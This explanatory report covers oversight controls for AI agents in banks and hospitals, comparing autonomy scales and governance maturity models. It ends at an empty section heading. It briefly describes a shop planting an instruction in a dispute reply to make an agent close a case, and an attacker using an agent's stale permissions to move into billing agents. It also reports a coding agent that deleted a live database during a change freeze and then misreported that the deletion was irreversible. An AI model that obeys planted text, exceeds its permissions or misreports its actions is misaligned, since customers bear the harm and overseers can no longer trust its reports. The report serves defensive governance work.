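# Oversight controls for AI agents in regulated industries, by governance maturity and level of autonomy

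## AI agents and oversight in regulated industries

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. Banks, hospitals and energy companies have begun using agents, and each has to decide what an agent may access or change, when a person must step in, and who is accountable for the result.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. It uses a working definition based on common features, in which agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents are built around a language model, with written instructions, often a memory, and tools that let the model search a database, send a message or post a payment. Without the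 tools, an agent of this kind is roughly a chatbot.

A predictive model takes in data and returns a number or a class, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A chatbot returns text. In both cases, a person or another program must act on the output before anything else changes. An agent can take that action itself. According to Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One’s AI stairway to heaven*, the US card lender Capital One deliberately keeps these technologies separate, letting its agent take minor actions such as booking appointments while still using traditional machine learning, with people involved, for credit decisions.

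Overseeing a model that only produces output mainly means checking whether the output is correct. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, notes that an agent can also use the wrong tool, expose sensitive information, or act outside its approved scope. IMDA likewise separates erroneous actions (an appointment on the wrong date) from unauthorised ones (a step that company policy reserves for human approval). An agent can correctly conclude that a customer deserves a refund, yet pay it without the authority to do so. Whoever oversees an agent therefore also has to check whether each action was authorised, whether some limit bounded it, and whether anyone can undo it.

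### A disputed card payment

When a bank customer reports a $180 charge from a shop she does not recognise, the bank may start a chargeback, which EY defines as the formal process for reversing a card transaction and returning the money to the consumer. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Landes in *Visa Just Unleashed AI to Fight the 106 Million Chargebacks Piling Up*.

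When a customer disputes a card charge, a predictive model could score the charge for fraud, and a chatbot could explain how to file a claim. An agent could handle the whole case. It could read her message, fetch the transaction and her history of disputes, and judge whether the charge looks like theft or a forgotten subscription. It could then credit her account while the case is open, file the claim with the card network, read the shop's reply, write to her and close the case.

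Banks have been more cautious than that, at least in the deployments that the trade press describes. *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that BMO, a Canadian bank, announced an agent in November 2026 that its employees use to resolve clients' card problems. *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* (American Banker) describes a service from Visa and the software company ServiceNow in which AI analyses the data and a human agent resolves the dispute. The fuller version is still the better one to follow because it has more points where a control could be placed.

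Some controls apply before the agent handles any cases. The bank decides whether the job needs an agent at all (IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows serve some tasks better), writes down what the agent may do, and tests it, partly by trying to make it do forbidden things, such as issue a $5,000 credit that should be blocked. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries also recommend releasing the agent in phases, with more access and independence only as continuous evaluation supports it.

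Controls can also apply just before each action. With runtime enforcement, software outside the model checks a request, such as crediting the customer's account, against fixed rules and can refuse it. With an approval gate, the agent must stop until an authorised person agrees to the request. The company Findustry AI already offers merchants a version of this for their side of such disputes. A merchant can let its agent handle every dispute under $300 and require human review for the rest, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions.

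How often the software checks an agent's permissions matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker compromises one component, uses the stale permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request addresses the use of stale permissions, but only keeping the agents properly separate addresses the spread to other agents. The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

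The bank can watch the agent while it runs and interrupt it. A check that looks at each credit singly would miss a suspicious pattern such as four hundred credits of $180 in ten minutes, because each credit looks ordinary by itself. The shop's reply is another weak spot, since the agent has to read it and a dishonest shop could plant a sentence that the model treats as an instruction to close the case. The consultancy Bain advises firms to keep the platform's instructions strictly separate from the content an agent reads. This is good advice but probably not a complete defence, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect controls on inputs to mitigate many such risks only partially. If the bank does stop the agent, it needs a manual or simpler automatic process as a fallback, which here means staff who can still work a dispute by hand.

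Controls after an agent acts consist of records, audit and repair. The harder an action is to undo, the more of the control has to come before it. The bank can take back a mistaken credit if the customer has not spent it, but it cannot unsend a letter. IMDA lists sent communications and payments among the irreversible actions for which firms should consider human approval.

Oversight controls are technical or organisational measures that limit, check, record, stop or correct what an agent does. People take part in two ways. A human-in-the-loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, like a clerk who signs off a $900 credit. A human-on-the-loop monitors the agent as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A supervisor watching a scrolling list of transactions, with no alerts and no stop button, does not meet that definition. Bain points out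 that nobody can review thousands of actions a day, and that a kill switch is useless without signals about when to use it. Approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. IMDA considers this a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

### Five basic controls

The bank can apply these controls only if it knows which agents it has, so it needs an inventory, or central list, of them. Bain recommends including agents in development, pilot and production, and recording each one's permissions, degree of autonomy, owner and permitted models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that systems deny access to any agent missing from the list, and that staff periodically compare the list with the agents actually running. The comparison guards against what IMDA calls agent sprawl, where agents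 multiply without central management.

Each entry needs a named owner. Suppose one agent retrieves the transaction in the dispute, another decides the outcome, and a third makes the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that fragmented logs can then make it hard to establish which part caused a wrong payment. A firm that has already named an owner at least knows who must act while others investigate. It is less clear how far to concentrate responsibility. Bain wants every action traced to the person who authorised it, and holds that person accountable. In a case study that IMDA includes, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for its report-drafting agents among an owner who answers for the use case, developers who look after guardrails and monitoring, and reviewers who approve the outputs. Dividing responsibility seems more realistic for a bank, provided the owner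 can still get the agent switched off.

A separate identity means that the agent signs in to the bank's systems with its own credentials. If it uses an employee's account instead, the records will attribute its actions, such as issuing a refund, to that employee. The US standards agency NIST is studying how to set up these identities. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the intended chain, which links an action to the nonhuman identity that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, not a finished standard, and the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. IMDA explains that current identity systems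 typically assume one individual with fixed permissions, so they handle poorly an agent that acts for several people or creates sub-agents.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that handles card disputes, for example, needs to read card transactions and post small credits, but not open mortgage files. IMDA also says users should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. Without such limits, a firm risks what security engineers call a confused deputy, where someone with few permissions uses an agent that has many. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool, then modifies contracts and approves payments.

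The logs in that scenario look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step. Logs are the last of the five controls, and they depend on the other four. A useful log records which tools the agent used, what it retrieved and what it changed, and the same agencies recommend denying agents write access to it. Bain also recommends that firms check what happened in the systems an agent touched instead of relying on the agent's own account. It cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then incorrectly reported that the deletion was irreversible.

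The case for these controls rests mostly on reasoning, constructed scenarios, occasional incidents, and experience with managing human users' access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that methods for evaluating the security of agents are still evolving. The controls are still sensible precautions. All five are recommendations in the texts cited here, though a sector's rules on access or record-keeping may make some of them compulsory.

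### What regulation adds

Any company could use that list, but a regulated firm has less freedom to ignore it. It typically needs a licence or similar permission to operate, a supervisor can inspect it and demand changes, and the law gives it duties to customers or patients beyond those in an ordinary contract. A breach can lead to fines, compensation or the loss of the licence. Bousetouane suggests that privacy and safety may matter most in healthcare, and fairness, disclosure, consumer protection and record-keeping in finance. Energy companies also have to maintain supply.

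These duties fall on the firm. An agent cannot hold a licence or compensate anyone, so when a bank's agent wrongly rejects a dispute, the bank is responsible. Buying the agent from a supplier does not generally change this. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. It advises these organisations to set terms for security, performance guarantees and data protection in the supplier's contract. The contract may let the bank recover its losses, but the customer's complaint is still against the bank.

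The texts that firms in regulated industries follow differ greatly in how binding they are, so it is easy to overstate what the rules already require. TechTarget's *4 governance pressures shaping enterprise AI* describes human-in-the-loop controls as structural requirements in finance, insurance and similar sectors. That is plausible as a description of cautious practice, but it overstates the law.

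Binding law comes from a legislature or an authority with the legal power to make rules, and breaking it brings penalties or legal claims. Examples include the EU AI Act, which sets obligations according to an AI system's risk and intended use, and HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, which applies to an agent's handling of patient records even though it long predates such agents. Supervisory guidance explains how a supervisor expects firms to meet their duties. A firm may meet them another way, but it should expect an examiner to ask why. A voluntary framework is binding only if a firm adopts it by contract or a rule refers to it. Examples include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

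Most texts written specifically for agents so far are guidance or voluntary frameworks. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the Singapore framework as a best-practice guide. The six agencies' document is easier to mistake for a binding rule, because government bodies wrote it and sternly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But these agencies handle cyber-security and do not license banks or hospitals, and they present their material as general advice. Taken literally, the advice would seem to rule out the full dispute agent, which handles personal data and money. IMDA's framework leaves room for a bank to build it, with human approval at points such as payments. The bank needs its own grounds for choosing, since neither text settles the matter.

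Those grounds come down to how much an agent may do alone and whether the organisation can operate the controls that this requires. The first depends on the task, specifically what the agent can access, how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it. On the second, Bousetouane, whose company ProofAgent.ai develops tools for assessing agents, argues that a capable agent is still unready if it lacks an owner, monitoring or a means of rollback, and that a firm can formally comply while its governance stays weak. Bain goes further and treats the maturity of a firm's controls as the limit on what it can responsibly do. Both have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is hard to dismiss. For example, a bank may have good reasons to let its agent issue $180 credits without approval but have nobody monitoring the alerts on Sundays.

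## Levels of autonomy, authority and consequence

People use phrases like "how much an agent may do alone" for four different things. For the bank's dispute agent, capability is what it could do if nobody restrained it, which might well be handling the whole case from first complaint to closing letter. Authority is the data, systems and actions it may use, such as reading card transactions and posting credits of up to $500. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Consequence is how bad, widespread and hard to undo the effects of a failure would be.

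Autonomy, authority and consequence can change separately. If a bank puts an approval gate in front of every credit, the agent's autonomy drops, but the model is just as capable, its access is the same, and a wrong credit that the approver misses does just as much damage.

Sources use these terms differently. IMDA calls authority the "action-space" and gives "capabilities" as another word for it, which blurs what an agent could do with what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from "agency", roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In its example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.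 *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) points out that firms already separate ability from permission for their employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a signature first.

### Five roles for the user

According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some autonomy scales measure how well the agent performs its task, while others describe the role of the agent or its user. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they base their scale on the role left to the user.

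The illustration uses the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 she is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it and they divide the work, though she can take over the agent's share at any point. At level 3 she is a consultant and may no longer be able to take over. The agent leads, asks her which literature to explore further and revises its work at her request. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her approval for something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

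Feng and colleagues list the controls that the user must have at each level. An operator invokes the agent or approves its actions. A collaborator needs a way to pass control back and forth and a shared view of progress, and a consultant needs a way to give more detailed feedback than a yes or no. An approver needs prompts for consequential actions, with conditions the approver can set. An observer needs only an off switch. The list gets shorter as autonomy rises because it covers only the user's controls, and a bank running a level 5 agent would want considerably more controls than an off switch.

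The central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this some support. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps with each new model if capability alone set autonomy. The data come mostly from programmers, and Anthropic concedes that the length of a stretch is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. The approval figures also complicate the claim, because users raised the autonomy, not developers. A firm that sets a level at launch should expect staff to raise it later if the settings let them.

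Feng and colleagues are less convincing on measurement. They propose running an agent on test tasks without help, then adding help round by round until it reaches a pass mark. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. But an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would need plenty of help to pass, so it would get a low level even though it would act alone and make mistakes in live use. A bank would learn more about an agent's autonomy from its settings and logs.

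### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches six levels of autonomy, structured like the scale for self-driving cars. Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security body, presents the levels to invite discussion, so they are not a standard that a firm could comply with or breach.

| Level | What people do | Controls that Reavis attaches |
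|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take every action themselves, using the AI's information | Checks on output quality and information leaks |
| 1 | Approve each action | An approval gate |
| 2 | Approve a plan or a batch of actions | Limits to the approved plan, progress monitoring, a way to pause, rollback |
| 3 | Set boundaries and handle exceptions | Machine-readable limits, software that blocks breaches, escalation, logs |
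| 4 | Watch for anomalies and intervene | Continuous monitoring, anomaly detection, a fast kill switch |
| 5 | Provide strategic oversight only | None that he considers adequate yet |

Higher levels also require stricter sign-off and review. A business owner might approve a level 1 system and review it once a year, while level 4 would need executives to accept the risk in writing and might need weekly reviews. Reavis also argues that limits must be enforced technically, because a policy that an agent should modify only development systems is meaningless if nothing stops it from changing live ones.

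The two schemes divide the range of autonomy in different places. Feng and colleagues classify agents by how the user works with them, so they separate a user who is a collaborator, and can take over the work, from one who is a consultant, and can only ask for changes. Reavis classifies agents by what a person has authorised, so he separates approving an action from approving a plan. His approach is probably more useful for a regulated firm, which may have to show an examiner who authorised a payment.

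The level numbers also differ between scales. The observer in Feng and colleagues' level 5 most resembles the person in Reavis's level 4, who watches and can use a kill switch. Reavis's level 5 covers AI that sets its own goals and may modify its own behaviour, which he considers unsuitable for any enterprise today. A bank learns very little from a supplier's description of its product as "level 3" unless the supplier names the scale.

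### Low, medium and high autonomy

Three bands of autonomy are enough for choosing controls. At low autonomy, the agent reads, drafts or recommends, and a person takes every action. At medium autonomy, the agent acts only after approval or within narrow limits set in advance. At high autonomy, it acts on its own across many steps while people monitor it and can intervene. Reavis, whose own scale has six levels, wonders whether three would be enough.

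Some published levels fit these bands more easily than others. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) fits most easily because its five levels name the agent's action: observe, draft, prepare for approval, execute within bounds, and execute high-impact work. Zheng and colleagues number their levels of permitted autonomy A1 to A5. At A1, the agent does one bounded task when called. The levels in between cover advice and supervised action, and at A5 the organisation has delegated authority to the agent outright.

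| Scheme | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1, if the agent only suggests | 1 with approved actions, 2, most of 3 and 4 | 5, and 4 if the agent decides when to ask |
| Reavis | 0 | 1, 2, and 3 with narrow limits | 4, and 3 with wide limits |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2, and A1 if the agent only returns results | A3, and A1 if the agent changes anything | A4, A5 |
| *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4 |

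Several of these placements are open to dispute. The approver's level is medium if the firm has listed the actions that need approval. If the agent decides which actions are consequential, it can do a lot without human review, so high is the safer label. What counts as narrow is also a matter of judgement. Reavis gives the example of an AI that may approve expenses of up to $1,000, which limits each claim tightly but doesn't cap the year's total.

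*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) converts the five user roles into risk scores differently, rating levels 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. This seems too lenient for level 2, where the agent already does its own share of the work.

Some commercial agents may fall outside all three bands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the five user roles to 30 deployed agents. It found that agents built on enterprise platforms often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved during the task. On some platforms the only way to intervene is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a firm using them can hardly claim that its staff are on the loop.

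### Hard cases

Suppose a hospital's agent drafts replies to patients and a nurse sends every one of them unchanged. This is classed as low autonomy because the nurse takes the action. Her acceptance rate by itself doesn't show whether she would catch a bad draft, since the drafts may all be good. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, and the hospital could also test her with a few deliberately wrong drafts. If she approves forty long replies in two minutes, the agent is effectively acting alone. Feng and colleagues similarly note that the risks of their top two levels become alike when the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval. The hospital can keep the low-autonomy label, which describes the set-up correctly, but it should choose controls as though the agent sent the replies itself.

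An approver can also read carefully and still approve the wrong thing. The screen might show "refund disputed charge, $180" while the actual request pays $1,800 or pays somebody else. If separate software builds the summary from the actual request, and the system will execute only that request, the person has approved the real action and the agent's autonomy is medium. If the agent writes its own summary, the person has approved only that summary, and the agent has high autonomy over everything it leaves out.

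Under IMDA's definition, an agent's autonomy depends on both how much freedom its instructions leave and how far people are involved. These criteria conflict for an agent that follows a fixed procedure to pay invoices every night, because it has almost no freedom but nobody looks at its payments. Medium autonomy fits best as long as software enforces the procedure. If the procedure exists only as a written instruction to the model, the agent can depart from it, and the case for medium is weak. In both cases, the agent's authority is a bigger concern than its autonomy, because one wrong account number could misdirect money every night.

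Even people who design risk scores can underrate an agent's authority. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing payments and claims, but they give their typical example 1 out of 3 for action authority, which on their scale is for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, and under their rules a single 3 would move the agent from the middle risk tier to the top one.

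Delegation between agents can also leave people out of approvals. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialist medical agent is that agent's user. An agent could therefore get its user's approval for every action without any person knowing. A regulated firm needs a definition that mentions people, though this one may be convenient for engineers. It also needs to know how many agents are between an action and the nearest person.

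A group of agents can also do more than any one of its members. Zheng and colleagues describe an ExxonMobil system in which one agent finds gaps in drilling data, another diagnoses the cause and another starts the repair. They rate each agent at the third of five capability levels and the whole system at the fourth. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the same risk tier as its riskiest member. This is a sensible minimum, but it could understate the risk of a system like ExxonMobil's.

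Finally, one agent may have different autonomy for different actions. IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. No single autonomy level describes this agent well, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of its 30 agents also operate across a range of levels. Reavis leaves open whether a system should have one level or several. Assigning a level to each kind of action seems clearly better, despite the extra paperwork.

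Dayos sorted its tickets by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. These criteria are good, but it seems doubtful that password resets and access requests are fully reversible, as Dayos treats them. Dayos can withdraw access that went to the wrong person, but that person will still know anything they read in the meantime.

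### Scoring three agents

Three hypothetical agents illustrate differences in autonomy, authority and consequence. A bank's complaint sorter reads incoming complaints around the clock and assigns each to a team, while a supervisor watches and can stop it. The bank's dispute agent credits customers up to $200 on its own and needs approval for larger credits. A hospital's dosing agent reads research and incident reports and drafts changes to the table of standard doses used by the hospital's infusion pumps. A pharmacist decides whether to approve each change and enters the approved ones by hand.

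The scores below run from 1 to 3 and loosely adapt the scale of Liu and colleagues. Autonomy is low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Authority is 1 for an agent that only reads or advises, 2 for one that changes records and 3 for one that executes transactions. Reversibility runs from fully reversible (1) to irreversible (3). The last score is for how many people a single wrong action could affect, from one person (1) through a department (2) to a whole hospital or the public (3). Adding the scores for reversibility and people affected gives a rough figure for consequence.

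| Agent | Autonomy | Authority | Reversibility | People affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint sorter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dispute agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dosing agent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The complaint sorter has the most autonomy and the dosing agent the least. Ranking the agents by consequence exactly reverses that order, and ranking them by authority puts the dispute agent first. A bank employee can move a misplaced complaint in seconds, but a customer may already have spent a credit issued by mistake. A wrong entry in the dosing table could reach every patient on that drug before anyone noticed, and nobody could undo a resulting overdose.

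The scores are rough, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people will score the same agent differently. A misplaced complaint might be a report of fraud in progress, which would raise the sorter's reversibility score to 2 and put it level with the dispute agent on consequence. If the table counted the people affected by a repeated fault instead of a single action, all three agents would score 3 in that column, and the order by consequence would stay the same. The table leaves out severity, and including it would probably put the dosing agent further ahead.

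The columns are hard to combine into one number. Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies criticality, autonomy, permissions and the reach of the harm. Its examples range from a content helper, which scores 1, to an agent that changes access policies in live systems, which scores 48. Multiplying the four basic scores above in a similar way gives the sorter 6, the dosing agent 9 and the dispute agent 12. The dosing agent drops to second because its low autonomy offsets its other scores. That is fair if the pharmacist really checks each change. If she enters whatever the agent drafts, its effective autonomy is 3 and its score rises to 27.

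Liu and colleagues avoid such discounts by putting an agent in the top tier if any dimension scores 3. On the scores above, all three agents would be in that tier, including the complaint sorter. The rule flags the dosing agent, but it doesn't help a firm decide where to focus its effort first.

In real usage, more autonomous actions can also carry less risk. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. These scores are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, a hospital would have little reason to guard the reminders more closely than the records.

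### Choosing controls from a level

A firm can choose the kind of control from the autonomy level alone, because the level defines when a person decides. If people approve each action, the firm needs an approval gate and approvers with time to review each request. If people set limits in advance, it needs software that enforces those limits. If people only monitor the agent, the firm needs alerts, a way to stop the agent and a fallback.

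How strict those controls should be depends on more than the agent's level of autonomy. IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely an error is, and the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's actions and their reversibility as factors in how much harm the error does. A firm therefore can't use the level alone to decide whether the limit on a credit should be $20 or $2,000, or whether the approver should be a clerk or a consultant physician. Reavis largely agrees and suggests a matrix of autonomy against type of action. For financial transactions, the matrix might require approval of each one at level 1, limits on batches at level 2, and caps on amounts and vendors at level 3.

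It makes more sense to set an agent's autonomy according to the possible consequences than the other way round. Zheng and colleagues first assess what an agent is capable of, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then ask how much of that autonomy the organisation can accept given the possible impact, reversibility and accountability. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the agent needs a redesign. ExxonMobil's system for oil-field engineers could act under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be corrected once it is down a well. Despite this low level of autonomy, fixed verification tools still check the system's reasoning before an engineer decides.

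The company's data-repair system could run unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt other systems. Zheng and colleagues would let an organisation start such a system in an advisory role and allow it to act once the methods for reversing its repairs had matured. They would also return it to the advisory role if conditions got worse, even if the model had not changed.

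## Governance maturity and how it is measured

Governance maturity is how reliably an organisation can operate its controls over AI, and most models grade it in four or five levels. It describes the organisation rather than its agents, as with ExxonMobil's ability to reverse a bad repair. A mature bank can list its agents, name the owner of each, notice when one goes wrong and stop it, even outside working hours. An immature bank may promise all of this in a policy but be unable to do it reliably.

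The term "governance level" is clearest when it refers only to an organisation's maturity. People also use it for the risk of a particular use, the quality of a particular agent and the state of a firm's paperwork, which are better called risk tier, release readiness and compliance. Maturity doesn't determine any of these. Drafting drug doses is a high-risk use in any hospital, however well run. A bank can be well governed and still install a badly built agent, or install a well-built one and have nobody read the alerts. A firm can hold every document that a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 calls for and still have no working off switch.

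Maturity models for agents are voluntary, and reaching a level in one does not make a firm legally compliant. A regulator would still look at the particular system and how people oversee it. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) blurs maturity and compliance when it calls firms at its second-highest level "Article 14 compliant by construction", referring to the EU AI Act's article on human oversight.

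### Origins in software engineering

Around 1990 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to judge whether a contractor was likely to deliver working software. At level 1 (initial), success depends on capable individuals. At level 2 (repeatable), projects have enough basic management to repeat an earlier success. At level 3 (defined), the whole organisation works to a standard process. At level 4 (managed), the organisation measures that process, and at level 5 (optimizing), it uses the measurements to improve the process.

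The successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, keeps five levels. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes several related schemes, including ISO/IEC 33020, which rates a single process on six levels from incomplete to innovating, and OWASP SAMM, which rates an organisation's software security programme. In this tradition, a team of assessors collects evidence before assigning a level. Maturity models for AI agents follow the levels more closely than they follow this assessment method. *AgentStripes* found that models that grade whole companies rely on self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation.

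### A healthcare model

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes four levels of governance maturity. At Level 1 (ad hoc), a hospital runs isolated agents, such as a chatbot that answers common questions. At Level 2 (managed), agents have managed identities and share access controls and logging. At Level 3 (integrated), they work from shared information under common policies. At Level 4 (optimized), a central orchestrator sets priorities among the agents and resolves conflicts between them.

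To advance, a hospital must meet all seven of the next level's thresholds at the same time.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | under 50% | at least 80% | at least 95% | at least 99% |
| Median time to revoke credentials after retirement or a change of scope | over 30 days | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less |
| Tool calls logged | under 25% | at least 60% | at least 85% | at least 95% |
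| Agents running without an active owner or approval | over 20% | 10% or less | 5% or less | 2% or less |
| Workflows limited to the minimum patient data | under 40% | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 95% |
| Agents outside their approved configuration | over 30% | 15% or less | 8% or less | 3% or less |
| Incidents per agent per month | over 0.15 | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.02 or less |

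The all-or-nothing rule is sensible because it stops a hospital from offsetting unlogged actions with good ownership records. The numbers are less firmly grounded than they look, since Prakash and colleagues attribute them variously to experts, regulatory expectation and assumption, and acknowledge that HIPAA prescribes no controls specific to agents. The incident threshold is also harsh on small hospitals. If a hospital has four agents, a single incident gives a monthly rate of 0.25, which is a Level 1 figure, while a hospital that never notices its incidents gets a better rate.

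The thresholds can also be inconsistent with the descriptions. A clinic with three simple, isolated agents would not need the orchestrator that Level 4 is supposed to involve, but it could meet every Level 4 threshold without one.

### The CASE model

CASE divides governance into four layers: the single agent (control theory), groups of agents that affect one another (complex adaptive systems), the people who supervise them (supervisory cybernetics), and the operation of the whole fleet (engineering operations). The name comes from the disciplines in parentheses, which Telukunta and colleagues assign to the layers. The model has five levels, each with a criterion for leaving it.

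| Level | What the firm has | What it must show to advance |
|---|---|---|
| L0, ad hoc | Instructions in prompts and informal review | A first live agent that the firm monitors and corrects, with audited monitoring |
| L1, controlled | Monitoring and a means of intervention for each agent | A monitored map of how its agents affect one another |
| L2, emergence-aware | Controls that stop errors spreading between agents | A calculation, for every team, that supervisors can cope at peak load |
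| L3, requisite | Tiered supervision with measured capacity | Autonomy that rises and falls with a live error budget |
| L4, autonomic | People who govern the limits, not each agent | Nothing further, but certification must be renewed after changes |

The test for leaving L2 is whether people's capacity, multiplied by the help their software gives them, is enough for the variety of agent behaviour that needs handling. Suppose, as a crude stand-in for variety, that a bank's agents raise 400 cases in the busiest hour and five reviewers can handle 20 each. The software must quadruple the reviewers' capacity by grouping cases or settling the routine ones. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the real quantities are hard to estimate precisely, so two firms could pass this test using very different calculations.

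An error budget is the number of bad decisions a firm will tolerate over a period. If a bank wants 99.5% of its dispute agent's decisions to be sound, its budget is 50 errors per 10,000 decisions. As the agent uses up the budget, the bank sends more of the agent's work to people.

Assessors also score each layer from 0 to 1 against a list of control mechanisms. A layer earns 0.25 if at least a quarter of its mechanisms run on some live agents, and 0.50 if at least half run on all critical agents and the firm measures the coverage. For 0.75, all of them must run across the fleet, with drills at least once a year for every mechanism that people can exercise. A score of 1 also requires the firm to measure how well the mechanisms work. The overall index is then

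index = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average layer score

and L1, L2, L3 and L4 begin at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.

Telukunta and colleagues give the example of a firm with scores of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Its average is 0.56, but its index is only 0.375, which is L1. Raising the first score by 0.25 would lift the index to 0.40, while raising the second by the same amount would lift it to 0.55, which is L2. The index therefore gives firms a reason to spend money on their weakest areas.

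The index and the criteria for advancing can place the same firm at different levels. A firm with one well-monitored agent meets the criterion for leaving L0, but it scores zero on the layer for interacting agents because the scoring rules have no option to mark that layer as irrelevant. To reach L1 on the index, it would need to average 0.83 on the other three layers.

### What the models grade

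Process models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a firm has adopted them. Telukunta and colleagues classify Acharya's Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model as a process model. It has five levels across twelve domains and builds on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Acharya's model is easy to confuse with the Agentic Governance Maturity Model, a draft that the Cloud Security Alliance circulated in March 2026.

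CASE is mainly about technical coupling, meaning how a failure in one layer strains the others. It is presented as a scientific model rather than a process model, which seems a little generous, since much of the evidence it calls for, such as drill records and escalation agreements, documents process. The healthcare model combines process measures with descriptions of scale, because its upper levels assume a growing, connected fleet. This makes it easy to mistake having more agents for governing them better. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) has a narrower scope. Its six levels grade how well an enterprise has settled who or what may make each decision. At the lowest level, that knowledge exists only in people's heads.

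Both the healthcare model and CASE require a firm to have documented control over its agents' identities and actions, and both limit how far strength in one area can offset weakness in another. The healthcare model allows no offsetting. CASE allows some, but a firm that scores zero in any layer can't score above 0.30 overall.

### A hospital that has never stopped an agent

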